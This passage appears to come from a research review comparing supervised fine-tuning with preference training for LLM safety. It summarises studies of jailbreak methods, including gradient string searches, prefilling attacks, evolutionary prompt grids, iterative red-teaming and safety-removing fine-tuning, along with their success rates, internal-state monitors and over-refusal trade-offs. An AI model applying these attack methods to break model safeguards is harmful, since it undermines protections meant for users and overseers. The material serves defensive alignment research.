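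A second experiment in the report may count against the need for RLHF. Touvron and colleagues kept about 900,000 helpfulness samples fixed and added 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety samples. As the share grew, the average safety score rose sharply and the worst answers gradually disappeared. The report introduces this as a test of safety data "in the RLHF stage", but the procedure it describes is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The team followed the steps in the report's SFT section and trained the pretrained model for two epochs, or passes through the data.

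If the experiment was supervised, then training on safe answers also reduced the tail of unsafe answers. The test was fairer in one respect, because SFT does not train a model to raise its score from the reward model that grades it. The result still doesn't show that human demonstrations are enough. A hundred thousand samples is far more than the few thousand that annotators had written, so most of the answers probably came from elsewhere, and preferences may have been used to choose them.

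More safety data also led to more over-refusal. It remained rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05% even with all the safety data, but was much more common on 210 harmless prompts that Meta had written to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack.

### Safe on ordinary tests, easy to break

*Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of SFT models with preference-trained models under attack. Meade and colleagues studied 13 open models, six of which had received safety training with RLHF or DPO: two each from Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama 2 and the Starling family. The main attack was an automated search that uses a model's inner workings to find a string of text that makes it comply with harmful requests. They usually ran three searches per target, each for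 up to 24 hours on 25 requests. Another model, Llama-Guard, classified the answers as harmful or not.

They first tested whether strings found on one model would work on others, as earlier research had suggested. Strings found on the SFT models Vicuna and Guanaco broke several other models without preference-based safety training, but had almost no effect on any of the six preference-trained ones. Two other attack methods produced the same pattern. Strings found on one preference-trained model did not reliably break another, even within the same family.

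Next they gave harmful requests, with no attack attached, to models that had learned safety by SFT alone. An earlier version of the work, *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024), lists the share of harmful answers, averaged over five safety tests. The last column below shows how much the attack had raised that share on the 25 requests after 100 steps of a search that averaged about 1,730.

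| Model | Safety training | Harmful answers without attack | Increase after 100 search steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | RLHF | 0.0% | 0 points |
| Starling-7B-β | Preference training | 1.0% | 0 points |
| DistilLlama2-7B | SFT on Llama2-7B-Chat's answers | 0.2% | 40 points or more |
| Saferpaca-7B | SFT including a few hundred safety demonstrations | 2.1% | 40 points or more |
| SelfAlign-7B | SFT on model-written answers that follow human guidelines | 4.8% | 40 points or more |
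| Vicuna-7B | SFT in imitation of a larger model | 12.0% | 40 points or more |

Llama2-7B-Chat showed little or no advantage over DistilLlama2-7B on the ordinary tests, but the difference under attack was very large. There were only 25 requests, so each successful attack counts for four percentage points, and a 40-point difference means ten more harmful answers.

The strings that broke SFT models also worked on requests not used in the search. All four SFT models shown in the main results failed more often on 25 new requests from the same collection than on the original 25. The strings also worked on other subjects, including hate speech. An attacker who finds one such string can therefore reuse it on many other requests.

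Attacks on the preference-trained models mostly failed even when the search targeted those models directly. For Llama2-13B-Chat, two of the three strings drew no harmful answers. The average increase across the three was four points, so the third string must have worked on about three of the 25 requests. Meade and colleagues caution that a failed search does not prove that no working string exists.

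### What else differed between the models

The two groups differed in several ways besides preference training. Llama 2's safety tuning could draw on about 100,000 safety samples, compared with a few hundred demonstrations for Saferpaca. Several of the preference-trained models also underwent extensive human red-teaming. They came from only three families, and different developers chose the pretraining data, prompts and amount of safety work for each.

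Some models don't fit the pattern. Meade and colleagues classified OpenChat-3.5-7B as having no preference-based safety training, yet it also resisted transferred attacks. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo had preference training, but adversarial strings found using open models jailbroke it.

DistilLlama2 removes one of these differences. Meade and colleagues made it by training the pretrained Llama 2 model to copy Llama2-7B-Chat's answers to conversations that users had shared online. It started from the same pretrained model as Llama2-7B-Chat and learned to refuse in much the same way, but it did not gain that model's resistance to adversarial prompts. However, most of its training conversations were not written as attacks, whereas Meta's annotators wrote adversarial prompts for Llama2-7B-Chat's training. The result therefore shows that copying safe answers to everyday prompts is not enough, but not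 whether copying safe answers to attacks, as in supervised adversarial training, would be.

A better-controlled comparison in the same paper showed no benefit from preference training. Meade and colleagues trained two copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of preference pairs, one with SFT and the other with DPO. The DPO model broke as quickly as the SFT model and about as badly. Meade and colleagues suspect that the model or the dataset was too small for DPO to work properly. That is plausible, but this was the only pair in their study with matched data and a matched starting model.

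Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, ran matched comparisons on larger models and found a large benefit. They trained four base models on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a set of safety-annotated answer pairs, and tested them on four sets of risky prompts from other sources. The table gives the average share of answers that two judge models classified as harmful. Dr.DPO is a variant of DPO that allows for unreliable preference labels.

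| Base model | Untrained | SFT | DPO | Dr.DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 52.3% | 52.7% | 41.2% | 23.9% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 46.5% | 59.3% | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 46.3% | 64.0% | 22.9% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.0% | 62.4% | 14.4% | 1.1% |

SFT made three of the four models much worse, which suggests a problem with the answers they were trained to copy. If both answers in a pair are harmful, SFT trains the model to copy the less harmful one, while DPO can still teach it from the difference between them. This is an advantage of comparisons when the data contain few good answers, but a developer who had good safe answers would not have used harmful ones for SFT.

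The judges also disagreed widely about what was harmful. On HarmBench, a collection of prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, one judge labeled 87.5% of the untrained LLaMA-3-8B's answers harmful and the other 23.5%. DPO does better than SFT under both judges, but the percentages depend heavily on which judge is used.

### Reasoning models and better demonstrations

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and this can make them less safe. On AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions in seven categories of harm, Qwen3-8B's safety score in the deception category was 0.90 out of 1 with thinking mode off and 0.71 with it on. Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, argue that supervised training is not enough to repair such models and that reinforcement learning works better.

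They tried SFT on three published datasets of safe reasoning (SafeChain, R2D-R1 and STAR-1). They also tested a contrastive method that learns from pairs of safe and unsafe reasoning in R2D-R1. For reinforcement learning, they used the prompts from STAR-1 and a reward model trained on preference data. AIR-Bench, the second safety test, measures how often a model refuses requests across 314 types of risk. The last column in each half of the table below shows mean accuracy on four mathematics and science tests.

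| Training | DeepSeek-distilled 7B: AttaQ | AIR-Bench | Reasoning | Qwen3-8B: AttaQ | AIR-Bench | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.26 | 54.5% | 0.73 | 0.40 | 67.7% |
| SFT, SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 52.7% | 0.49 | 0.29 | 64.7% |
| SFT, R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 50.6% | 0.75 | 0.43 | 59.9% |
| SFT, STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 54.5% | 0.78 | 0.51 | 68.1% |
| Contrastive, R2D-R1 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 52.0% | 0.79 | 0.55 | 64.9% |
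| Reinforcement learning, STAR-1 prompts | 0.78 | 0.66 | 55.9% | 0.81 | 0.58 | 68.5% |

Reinforcement learning produced the best safety scores on both models, but the choice of demonstrations mattered more than the choice of method. On the DeepSeek-distilled model, switching the demonstrations from SafeChain to STAR-1 raised the AttaQ score by 0.39, while switching from SFT on STAR-1 to reinforcement learning added 0.02. The gain from reinforcement learning was larger on AIR-Bench, at 0.07 on each model. AIR-Bench gives higher scores for refusals, so some of that gain could come from the models refusing more readily.

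Jia and colleagues also report that SFT damages reasoning. The damage was clear with R2D-R1 and SafeChain. STAR-1 did not lower average reasoning accuracy, although the DeepSeek-distilled model's accuracy fell by 1.7 points on one test, of graduate-level science questions. The contrastive method, which learns from pairs, also lowered reasoning accuracy.

SFT was also less dependable across model families. The answers in STAR-1 came from DeepSeek-R1, and training on them raised the AttaQ score by 0.39 for the DeepSeek-distilled model but by only 0.02 for IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny. Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch between the source of the answers and the model being trained because it uses the model's own answers (on-policy data), which does not require preferences.

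*Beyond SFT* has a more basic limit as evidence about attacks, because its tests did not include targeted adversarial attacks, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. They tested whether models complied with harmful requests, and Meade and colleagues' SFT models looked safe on very similar tests.

Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, did use attacks, and also found that the content of the demonstrations matters a great deal. They trained Llama-2-7B in several ways and tested it with requests disguised by methods including changes of writing style, persuasion, encoding and translation into other languages. The average attack success rate was 41% for the base model and 26% after SFT on ordinary safe answers. It fell to 7.6% when the demonstrations also explained the reasoning behind each answer, and that step used no preference data.

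DPO lowered the attack success rate further. Persuasion attacks succeeded 7.6% of the time against the model trained on written-out reasoning and 1.5% of the time against the DPO version. For undisguised harmful requests, the rates were 14.1% and 6.6%. Preference training therefore helped in this experiment, but most of the improvement over the base model came from better demonstrations.

### How preference-trained models still fail

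Preference training may be better than SFT, but it has not made models secure. After plain DPO, Yang and colleagues' LLaMA-3-8B gave harmful answers to 41% of HarmBench prompts according to one judge and 28.5% according to the other. Dr.DPO cut those figures to 2% and 0%, but the test used a fixed list of prompts.

A fixed list of prompts understates the danger, because real attackers read the model's answer, change their approach and try again. Anthropic's crowdworkers did this by hand in 2022 and still drew many harmful answers from RLHF models. Meade and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion on breaking leading safety-aligned models with simple adaptive attacks. *Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026) reviews the field and describes aligned models as still vulnerable to automated searches and to attacks that repeatedly reword a harmful request until it seems legitimate.

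Hu and colleagues' explanation is that refusals depend on recognizing surface signs of harm, so an unfamiliar disguise can get past them. They examined the internal states of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat, one of the models that had resisted Meade and colleagues' searches well. They switched off the parts of each network that were most useful for telling true answers from false ones on reasoning questions. Performance on those questions fell to about chance, but the internal states still separated safe from unsafe answers almost perfectly. The experiment supports their explanation only indirectly, because a network can contain information that doesn't cause its refusals.

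Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, measured how much DPO can add and how easily the gain disappears. They started with three released chat models, two Qwen2.5 and one Llama 3.1, ranging from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. After further DPO on safety data, the success rate of one well-known attack fell from 41% to 3%, and that of another fell from 29% to 2%. Over-refusal rose from 21% to 28% on a test of harmless requests that look harmful.

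They then fine-tuned the DPO models on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary, harmless instructions and answers. The attack success rates rose again, to 44% and 15%. The same fine-tuning raised the rates to 74% and 39% in the models without the extra DPO, so the DPO models kept part of their protection.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports a steeper collapse. A Llama 3.1 model trained for safety with DPO gave no harmful answers on a test of harmful requests. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless Alpaca examples, it gave harmful answers to 67% of those requests. Using 5,000 examples raised that rate by less than one percentage point.

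Fine-tuning is a different threat from an adversarial prompt because it changes the model itself. It matters most for open models and for services that let customers train their own versions of a model, since customers can weaken its safety without meaning to. Guan and colleagues tried to defend one such weakened model, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with DPO, without retraining it. They added a monitor that used the model's internal states to classify answers and blocked those it classified as unsafe, and the average attack success rate fell from 50% to 4%.

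## Can supervised training on adversarial prompts do the same job?

Several of the preference-trained models that resisted attack in Meade and colleagues' study were also trained on adversarial prompts. The resistance may come from those prompts, with the choice of loss hardly mattering. If so, SFT on safe answers to attacks should work about as well as preference training.

Experiments support part of this explanation. SFT on adversarial prompts can cut attack success rates sharply, sometimes even for attacks not in the training data. In most of these experiments, though, preference data had already shaped the starting model or helped select the answers it was trained to copy.

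### Red-teaming in rounds

A model's weak points change as it trains, so a fixed list of attacks soon goes out of date. Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MART*, dealt with this by training an attacker alongside its target. They gave LLaMA-65B ordinary SFT on about 3,850 examples, taken from LIMA's data and a crowdsourced collection, and used the result as the starting point for both models. The attacker then practised on about 1,700 human-written adversarial prompts, learning to turn one prompt into another on the same topic and in the same style. Each round had five steps:

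1. The attacker takes prompts that worked in the previous round and writes new ones like them.
2. The target answers the new prompts.
3. Two reward models score each answer, one for safety and one for helpfulness.
4. Prompts that drew answers with low safety scores become training data for the attacker.
5. Answers that score well on both measures become demonstrations for the target, which trains on them with the SFT loss.

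Few answers passed both cut-offs in the first round, so Ge and colleagues also generated answers from the target model with a safety instruction in front of the prompt, then left the instruction out of the training data. They stopped after four rounds, when the attacker succeeded only about 10% of the time and produced too few useful examples.

The table gives the share of answers that the safety reward model classified as unsafe.

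| Test prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts from the same human-written set | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Anthropic's red-teaming prompts | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| The attacker's newest prompts | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

The same reward model had selected the training answers, so these figures probably overstate the improvement. Human annotators found a smaller one, with unsafe answers falling from 17.2% to 8.0% on the first set and from 12.1% to 4.9% on Anthropic's prompts. They classified 4.2% and 1.6% of Llama 2-Chat 70B's answers as unsafe. That model had RLHF, but it also had a newer base model and far more human red-teaming, so its lower rates can't be attributed to RLHF alone.

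MART uses a supervised loss, but it selects its training data with two reward models from the Llama 2 project, which were trained on human comparisons. In effect, it is rejection-sampling fine-tuning on adversarial prompts. It combines comparisons, on-policy data and extra prompts, and lacks only the negative signal. Ge and colleagues found that safety and helpfulness stayed fairly stable when they made the selection cut-offs stricter or looser. They did not train on unselected answers, so the reward models' contribution is unknown.

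The improvement on Anthropic's prompts shows that the training helped against attacks by other writers. It is weaker evidence about new kinds of attack, because people wrote both sets in ordinary language. In a side experiment, Ge and colleagues replaced the attacker's prompts with strings found by automated search. One round of training made the strings much less effective but did little to protect the target against human-written prompts.

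### Searching again after the fix

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) uses an evolutionary search to find attacks. The search fills a grid of ten risk categories, such as criminal planning, by ten attack styles, such as role play. Each cell holds the most effective prompt found so far for that combination. At each step, a language model rewrites a prompt from one cell to suit another. A judge model then compares the target model's answers to the new prompt and to that cell's current prompt, and the cell keeps the prompt that drew the more harmful answer.

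After 2,000 search steps against Llama 2-chat 7B, about 92% of the prompts in the grid succeeded as attacks. The model had been through Meta's safety RLHF, so preference training had left it vulnerable to a sustained search for adversarial prompts in ordinary language.

Samvelyan and colleagues then tried to repair the model with SFT. They ran the search 15 times and trained the model on 1,200 of the resulting prompts, each paired with a refusal written by the larger Llama 2-chat 70B under a special safety instruction. The attack success rate on the other 300 prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%. The success rate of PAIR, an attack in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a harmful request, fell from 14% to zero. But PAIR was a fairly weak attack on this model even before the training. On the same list of harmful requests, it found 14 successful prompts, while the grid search found 66.

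Rerunning the grid search on the repaired model was a harder test, and 39% of the final prompts worked. That was less than half the original rate, but it showed that the near-perfect results on held-out prompts had greatly overstated the protection against an attacker who can adapt.

No reward model selected these demonstrations, but both the model being fine-tuned and the model that wrote the refusals had already been trained with RLHF. The experiment therefore shows that SFT can add a great deal to preference training, but not what SFT would have achieved without preference training.

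### Safety in the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety-trained models are easy to break because the training mostly changes how an answer begins. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96% of a set of harmful requests. On harmful answers, its token probabilities differed most from its base model's in the first few tokens.

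For a harmful answer $h$ to a prompt $x$, the probability splits into two parts:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Here $h_1$ is the first token and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. Suppose training lowers the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9. The whole answer then has probability 0.0009, so the model looks safe in ordinary tests. But if an attacker can supply the first token, the rest follows with probability 0.9.

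Attackers can often do this, because anyone who runs an open model can write the start of its answer, and some commercial services have offered the same feature. In one test of this technique, called a prefilling attack, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully 42% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57% of the time when given 40. Other attacks are less direct. For example, automated string searches usually look for text that makes the model likely to begin with something like "Sure, here is".

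Any training method may learn this shortcut because a few opening words can prevent most harmful answers. When Qi and colleagues forced the Llama-2-7B base model, which had no safety training, to begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 69% to 2%.

SFT and RLHF both leave this weakness. People who write demonstrations don't start a bomb recipe and then refuse halfway through, so SFT data has no examples of this. In RLHF, once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it rarely samples a harmful opening, so the reward has little chance to correct what follows one.

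DPO trains on complete harmful answers, but it has a similar loophole. An answer's score adds up the changes in log-probability across all its tokens, so a large drop in the first few can be enough to make the loss small. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a staged version on 200 rejected answers. Between tokens 20 and 100, the staged version suppressed unsafe tokens about 2.7 times as strongly, averaged over three models. Both versions learned from comparisons, so how far the suppression extends into an answer also depends on how developers run DPO.

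### Teaching a model to recover

Qi and colleagues used supervised training as their remedy. They collected 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. In half the training cases, the refusal came straight after the request, and in the rest it came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. One example starts to list the ingredients of a bomb, then switches to a refusal. They trained the model to produce only the refusal, not the harmful text before it. To keep its other behaviour stable, they also included ordinary instructions paired with the model's own earlier answers.

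The table shows attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat before and after this training. In the last two rows, the attacker tries many sampling settings, such as different levels of randomness, and keeps the most harmful answer.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| String search, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
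| String search, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

Only the prefilling attacks resemble the training examples, so these results are better evidence of protection against new kinds of attack than those from MART or Rainbow Teaming. But the protection was uneven, and the string search still succeeded almost one time in five.

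The "before" column also qualifies Meade and colleagues' finding that string searches mostly failed on preference-trained models, including Llama 2. Qi and colleagues ran ten searches and averaged the three most successful, which comes closer to what a patient attacker would achieve. By that measure, Llama 2 was still far from secure after RLHF. As with Rainbow Teaming, however, SFT improved a model that already had preference training.

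### Does the recovery last?

Qi and colleagues found that recovery training also reduced how much later fine-tuning damaged the model's safety. After fine-tuning on a dataset of dialogue summaries, the original Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 23.4% of harmful requests, compared with 2.1% for the version with recovery training. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples instead did much more damage, with rates of 88.9% and 55.2% respectively.

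Part of the damage from fine-tuning on the summaries came from starting at the full learning rate. When Qi and colleagues increased the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, the original model's rate was only 3.8%, and the recovery-trained model's was 0.6%.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) reported a much less encouraging result for Gemma-2-9B in *Any-Depth Alignment*. They gave a version with recovery training the first 100 tokens of a harmful answer, and it refused to continue about 90% of the time. After 50 steps of fine-tuning on Alpaca's ordinary instructions, it refused only about 10% of the time.

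The two findings are compatible because the tests differ. Qi and colleagues gave their fine-tuned models plain harmful requests, while Zhang and colleagues started theirs partway into a harmful answer. A model can still open with a refusal after losing the ability to stop partway through a harmful answer. Recovery examples add that ability to stop, so it matters that such brief fine-tuning nearly removed it. The base models and fine-tuning data also differed, and either could account for part of the gap.

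Zhang and colleagues found other limits before any further fine-tuning. With 500 harmful tokens in place, the recovery-trained Gemma refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests. Recovery training also gave no protection against AutoDAN, an automated attack that rewrites prompts in natural language. AutoDAN succeeded 94% of the time against the recovery-trained Gemma and 92% of the time against the original.

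Their alternative leaves the model's weights unchanged. While the model is answering, the system inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and reads the model's internal state at that point. A simple classifier then decides whether to stop the answer. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on Alpaca, this check still stopped over 99% of the answers that began with 100 tokens of harmful text. Fine-tuning had evidently removed the refusals but kept the internal information that separates harmful text from harmless text. The classifier learned from labelled harmful and harmless conversations, not comparisons. It protects a model only while the operator keeps it running.

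### Training on written principles

Models usually have to infer safety rules from demonstrations and reward scores. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the rules directly, which the company used for its o-series reasoning models, including o1.

OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data. It puts the relevant safety policy before each prompt and has a model write its reasoning and an answer. A grader with access to the policy filters the results. OpenAI removes the policy from the prompts and uses the examples that pass for SFT, so the model learns to recall the rules without seeing them. It then trains the model with reinforcement learning, using the same grader to supply rewards.

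In OpenAI's example, a user encodes a request for payment methods that the police can't trace. The model decodes the request in its reasoning, identifies the attempt to get around the policy, and refuses. Training a model to copy a refusal to a plainly worded request would not teach it these steps.

OpenAI calls the grader a reward model, but it scores answers using the written policy, so it works more like a rubric than a record of which answers people preferred.

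OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did. The models differ in much more than their safety training, and o1 went through both the supervised and reinforcement-learning stages, so this result doesn't show how much SFT contributed.

*Think-Reflect-Revise* (2025) reports results separately for each stage of a similar method, in which a model that handles images and text reflects on its answer using a safety policy. The results are given as the share of responses that are safe under attack.

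| Training | Average over three attacks | MML-M attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.9% | – |
| Reinforcement learning only | 81.6% | 59.5% |
| SFT only | 90.2% | 90.5% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | Near 100% | 97.0% |

SFT alone beat reinforcement learning alone, most clearly on the MML-M attack, plausibly because demonstrations show the model how to reflect on a policy, while reinforcement learning alone can reward such reflection only when the model happens to produce it. Adding reinforcement learning to SFT still removed about two-thirds of the remaining failures on MML-M. The results cover only one model family and three attacks, but they suggest that SFT itself makes the model safer, rather than only preparing it for reinforcement learning.

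The safety of the demonstrations also depends on the model that writes them. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) uses strong reasoning models as teachers to write training answers for weaker models, and finds that larger teacher models gave fewer harmful answers to the training prompts.

*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) compares its own supervised model, ReSA-SFT, with STAIR-DPO, which was trained on preferences. ReSA-SFT drafts an answer and checks whether it is safe before replying. It resisted jailbreaks better on average, although STAIR-DPO did slightly better against a few of the attacks. The two models had different training data and ways of reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss function. It does show that a well-designed supervised method can resist jailbreaks better than a strong preference-based one.

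The loss may still affect how a model refuses. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B using SFT, SFT on written-out reasoning, and ORPO, which adds a comparison between answers to the SFT loss. They found that how the network computed a refusal depended on the training method as well as the safety data. Two models can therefore refuse the same requests through different internal processes, and an attack that disrupts one process may not disrupt the other.

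### The cost in over-refusal

A model that refuses everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so each of these gains needs checking against how often the model refuses harmless requests. The available measurements of those refusals vary a good deal.

| Training | Measure on harmless prompts | Change |
|---|---|---|
| MART (Ge and colleagues) | Helpfulness score | 3–4% lower after round 4 than after round 1 |
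| SFT on Rainbow Teaming prompts (Samvelyan and colleagues) | Helpfulness score | 0.518 to 0.513 |
| Recovery examples, Llama 2 (Qi and colleagues) | Win rate against an older OpenAI model | 51.8% to 49.5% |
| Recovery examples, Gemma 2 (Zhang and colleagues) | Refusals on XSTest | 14.0% to 12.8% |

The first three rows show small losses in general helpfulness but don't cover over-refusal, which XSTest measures with safe prompts that contain alarming words. Recovery training did not make Gemma 2 refuse more of these prompts. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless say the method substantially increases over-refusal, and report that it did so for Llama 2, so the effect seems to depend on the model.

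MART's helpfulness filter probably limited the loss of helpfulness. When a user asked for a tweet accusing everyone in San Francisco of taking hard drugs, the target model's blunt refusal scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness, so it wasn't used as a demonstration. Another answer responded to a question about dodging tax with advice on lowering it legally. It scored 0.91 for safety and 0.85 for helpfulness, so it was used. Rainbow Teaming's fine-tuning used only refusals as demonstrations, and Samvelyan and colleagues suggest mixing in helpfulness data to offset the small loss of helpfulness.

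Preference training can also cause over-refusal. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* reports that STAIR-DPO rejected many harmless requests, and suggests that this may be a trade-off for its strong resistance to attack. ReSA-SFT was more robust on average and over-refused less.

Written principles can help or hurt, depending on their form. OpenAI found that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and refused fewer safe requests on XSTest. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) reports that detailed safety codes made models safer only some of the time and consistently made them less helpful. Simple rules with worked cases, which can show where a rule stops applying, gave safety that carried over better to new situations. The paper's final method applied reinforcement learning to the model's own reasoning about such cases, which improved resistance to attack and reduced over-refusal.

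## Does staying reliable over a long conversation need preference training?

Most of the safety tests so far judged one answer at a time. A conversation gives a model many chances to go wrong, and each answer becomes part of the text it reads before writing the next one. Long conversations can fail in several ways, and the evidence on training differs for each:

- **Losing the task:** A user asks for a cheap way to the airport, then adds that the flight leaves in an hour, and the model goes on refining the cheap route.
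- **Drifting:** The model stops following an instruction from the start of the conversation, such as to reply only in French, or gradually leaves its usual character.
- **Giving way:** The user repeats a false claim until the model agrees with it.

### How errors compound

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of giving a bad answer at each turn, independently of the other turns. It will get through 50 turns without a bad answer only 36% of the time, because $0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$. To get through all 50 without one 90% of the time, it would need a failure rate of about 0.2% per turn.

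This calculation says nothing about what happens after a bad turn. Demonstrations usually show an expert continuing from an expert's earlier answers, so a model that learns by copying gets no practice in continuing from its own mistakes. In the worst case, one bad turn spoils every turn after it. If $\varepsilon$ is the chance of going wrong at each turn and $H$ is the number of turns, the expected number of bad turns is then

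$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\big) \approx \frac{\varepsilon H^2}{2}$$

The approximation holds while $\varepsilon H$ is small. With a 2% chance of going wrong, the figures are:

| Turns | Chance that all are good | Expected bad turns if the model recovers at once | Expected bad turns if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 67% | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| 50 | 36% | 1.0 | 18.8 |

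When a conversation goes from 10 turns to 20, the number of bad turns doubles for a model that recovers from its mistakes and nearly quadruples for one that doesn't. In 2010, Ross and Bagnell proved that errors can grow quadratically like this when a learner copies an expert, even in a problem with only three possible situations. This is the main theoretical reason to expect SFT to do badly in long conversations.

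Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the growth depends on the training loss. The older analysis counts how many individual decisions the learner gets wrong. SFT uses the log loss, whose total is the negative log-probability of the whole sequence. Training on it therefore limits how far the learner's complete sequences can differ from the expert's. With $n$ demonstrated sequences, $|\Pi|$ candidate models and up to one point of reward per turn, the bounds on the reward lost are roughly

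$$\frac{H^2\log|\Pi|}{n}\ \text{ when counting mistakes}, \qquad \frac{H\log|\Pi|}{n}\ \text{ with the log loss}$$

If the whole sequence is worth a fixed amount regardless of its length, the second bound doesn't grow with length. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner that copied the expert did no worse relative to it on longer tasks. Simplified tests on text generation mostly showed the same pattern, though less clearly.

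The better bound holds only if one of the candidate models matches the expert exactly, the learner uses the same parameters at every turn, and the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. A language model does reuse its parameters, but the people who write demonstrations vary their answers. When the expert's answers vary, Foster and colleagues prove that quadratic growth is sometimes unavoidable, although training with the log loss avoids it if the expert could still recover after a bad step. The theory also assumes demonstrations as long as the task itself, and a model trained on single exchanges has seen no demonstrations of that length.

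The standard remedy for compounding error is to let the learner act, then ask the expert what they would have done in each situation it reached. This produces on-policy data without requiring comparisons between answers. Severe compounding error is therefore a reason to train on the model's own conversations, but preferences are only one way of judging those conversations.

### Thirty dialogues and a lasting instruction

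LIMA's 1,000 training examples were all single exchanges, which helps explain why it failed to follow the prompt within three exchanges in most test dialogues. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 conversations to the training set, ten they wrote themselves and 20 they adapted from Stack Exchange comment threads. They retrained the model from the same base and held ten new conversations with the same prompts.

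The original version failed on 15 of 42 turns, and the new one failed on 1 of 46. The share of answers rated excellent rose from 45% to 76%. Zhou and colleagues also compared whole dialogues and found the new version significantly better in seven of the ten and tied in the other three.

In one example, the user asked each version where it would take a time machine, then asked it to turn its answer into a fictional essay. The original LIMA mostly repeated its first answer, about the Moon landing, and described the landing itself only after the user complained that the scene was missing. The retrained model wrote a story set in ancient Egypt. It then gave the story a title about ancient astronauts, and defended the title when the user pointed out that the story had no ancient astronauts in it.

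The improvement is too large to be luck, but ten chats of four or five turns are weak evidence about long conversations. One failure in 46 turns is a rate of about 2%. If that rate held and failures were independent, the model would complete 50 turns without a failure only about a third of the time. Still, 30 examples removed most of the failures, which were caused by the lack of conversations in the training data rather than by SFT itself.

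Meta ran into drifting while it was developing Llama 2. Its early RLHF models forgot an opening instruction, such as to act as a public figure, after a few turns, so preference training had not prevented the problem. The company's remedy, called ghost attention, changes the data used for fine-tuning:

1. Take a dialogue and attach the instruction to every user message, so that the model can't lose sight of it.
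2. Have the latest RLHF model write answers to these messages.
3. Delete the instruction from every message except the first.
4. Fine-tune the model on the result, ignoring the loss on all turns before the last.

The model learns to answer as if the user had just repeated the instruction. Meta built the training instructions from hobbies, languages and public figures, and shortened half of them to vary the wording. Meta reported that the model then stayed consistent for more than 20 turns, until it reached its maximum context length. The model also followed an instruction to answer only in haiku, a type of constraint that was not in the training set.

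Ghost attention adds no new preference comparisons, but it trains on answers from a model that had already been through several rounds of RLHF. The method is good evidence that supervised training can keep a model following an instruction over many turns, but weaker evidence about a model with no preference training.

### When users reveal a task bit by bit

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how badly models lose track of a task. They cut standard test questions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one mathematics problem, the user first asks how long before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. In later messages, the user adds that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. The conversation ends when the model gets the answer right or the user has nothing left to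 reveal.

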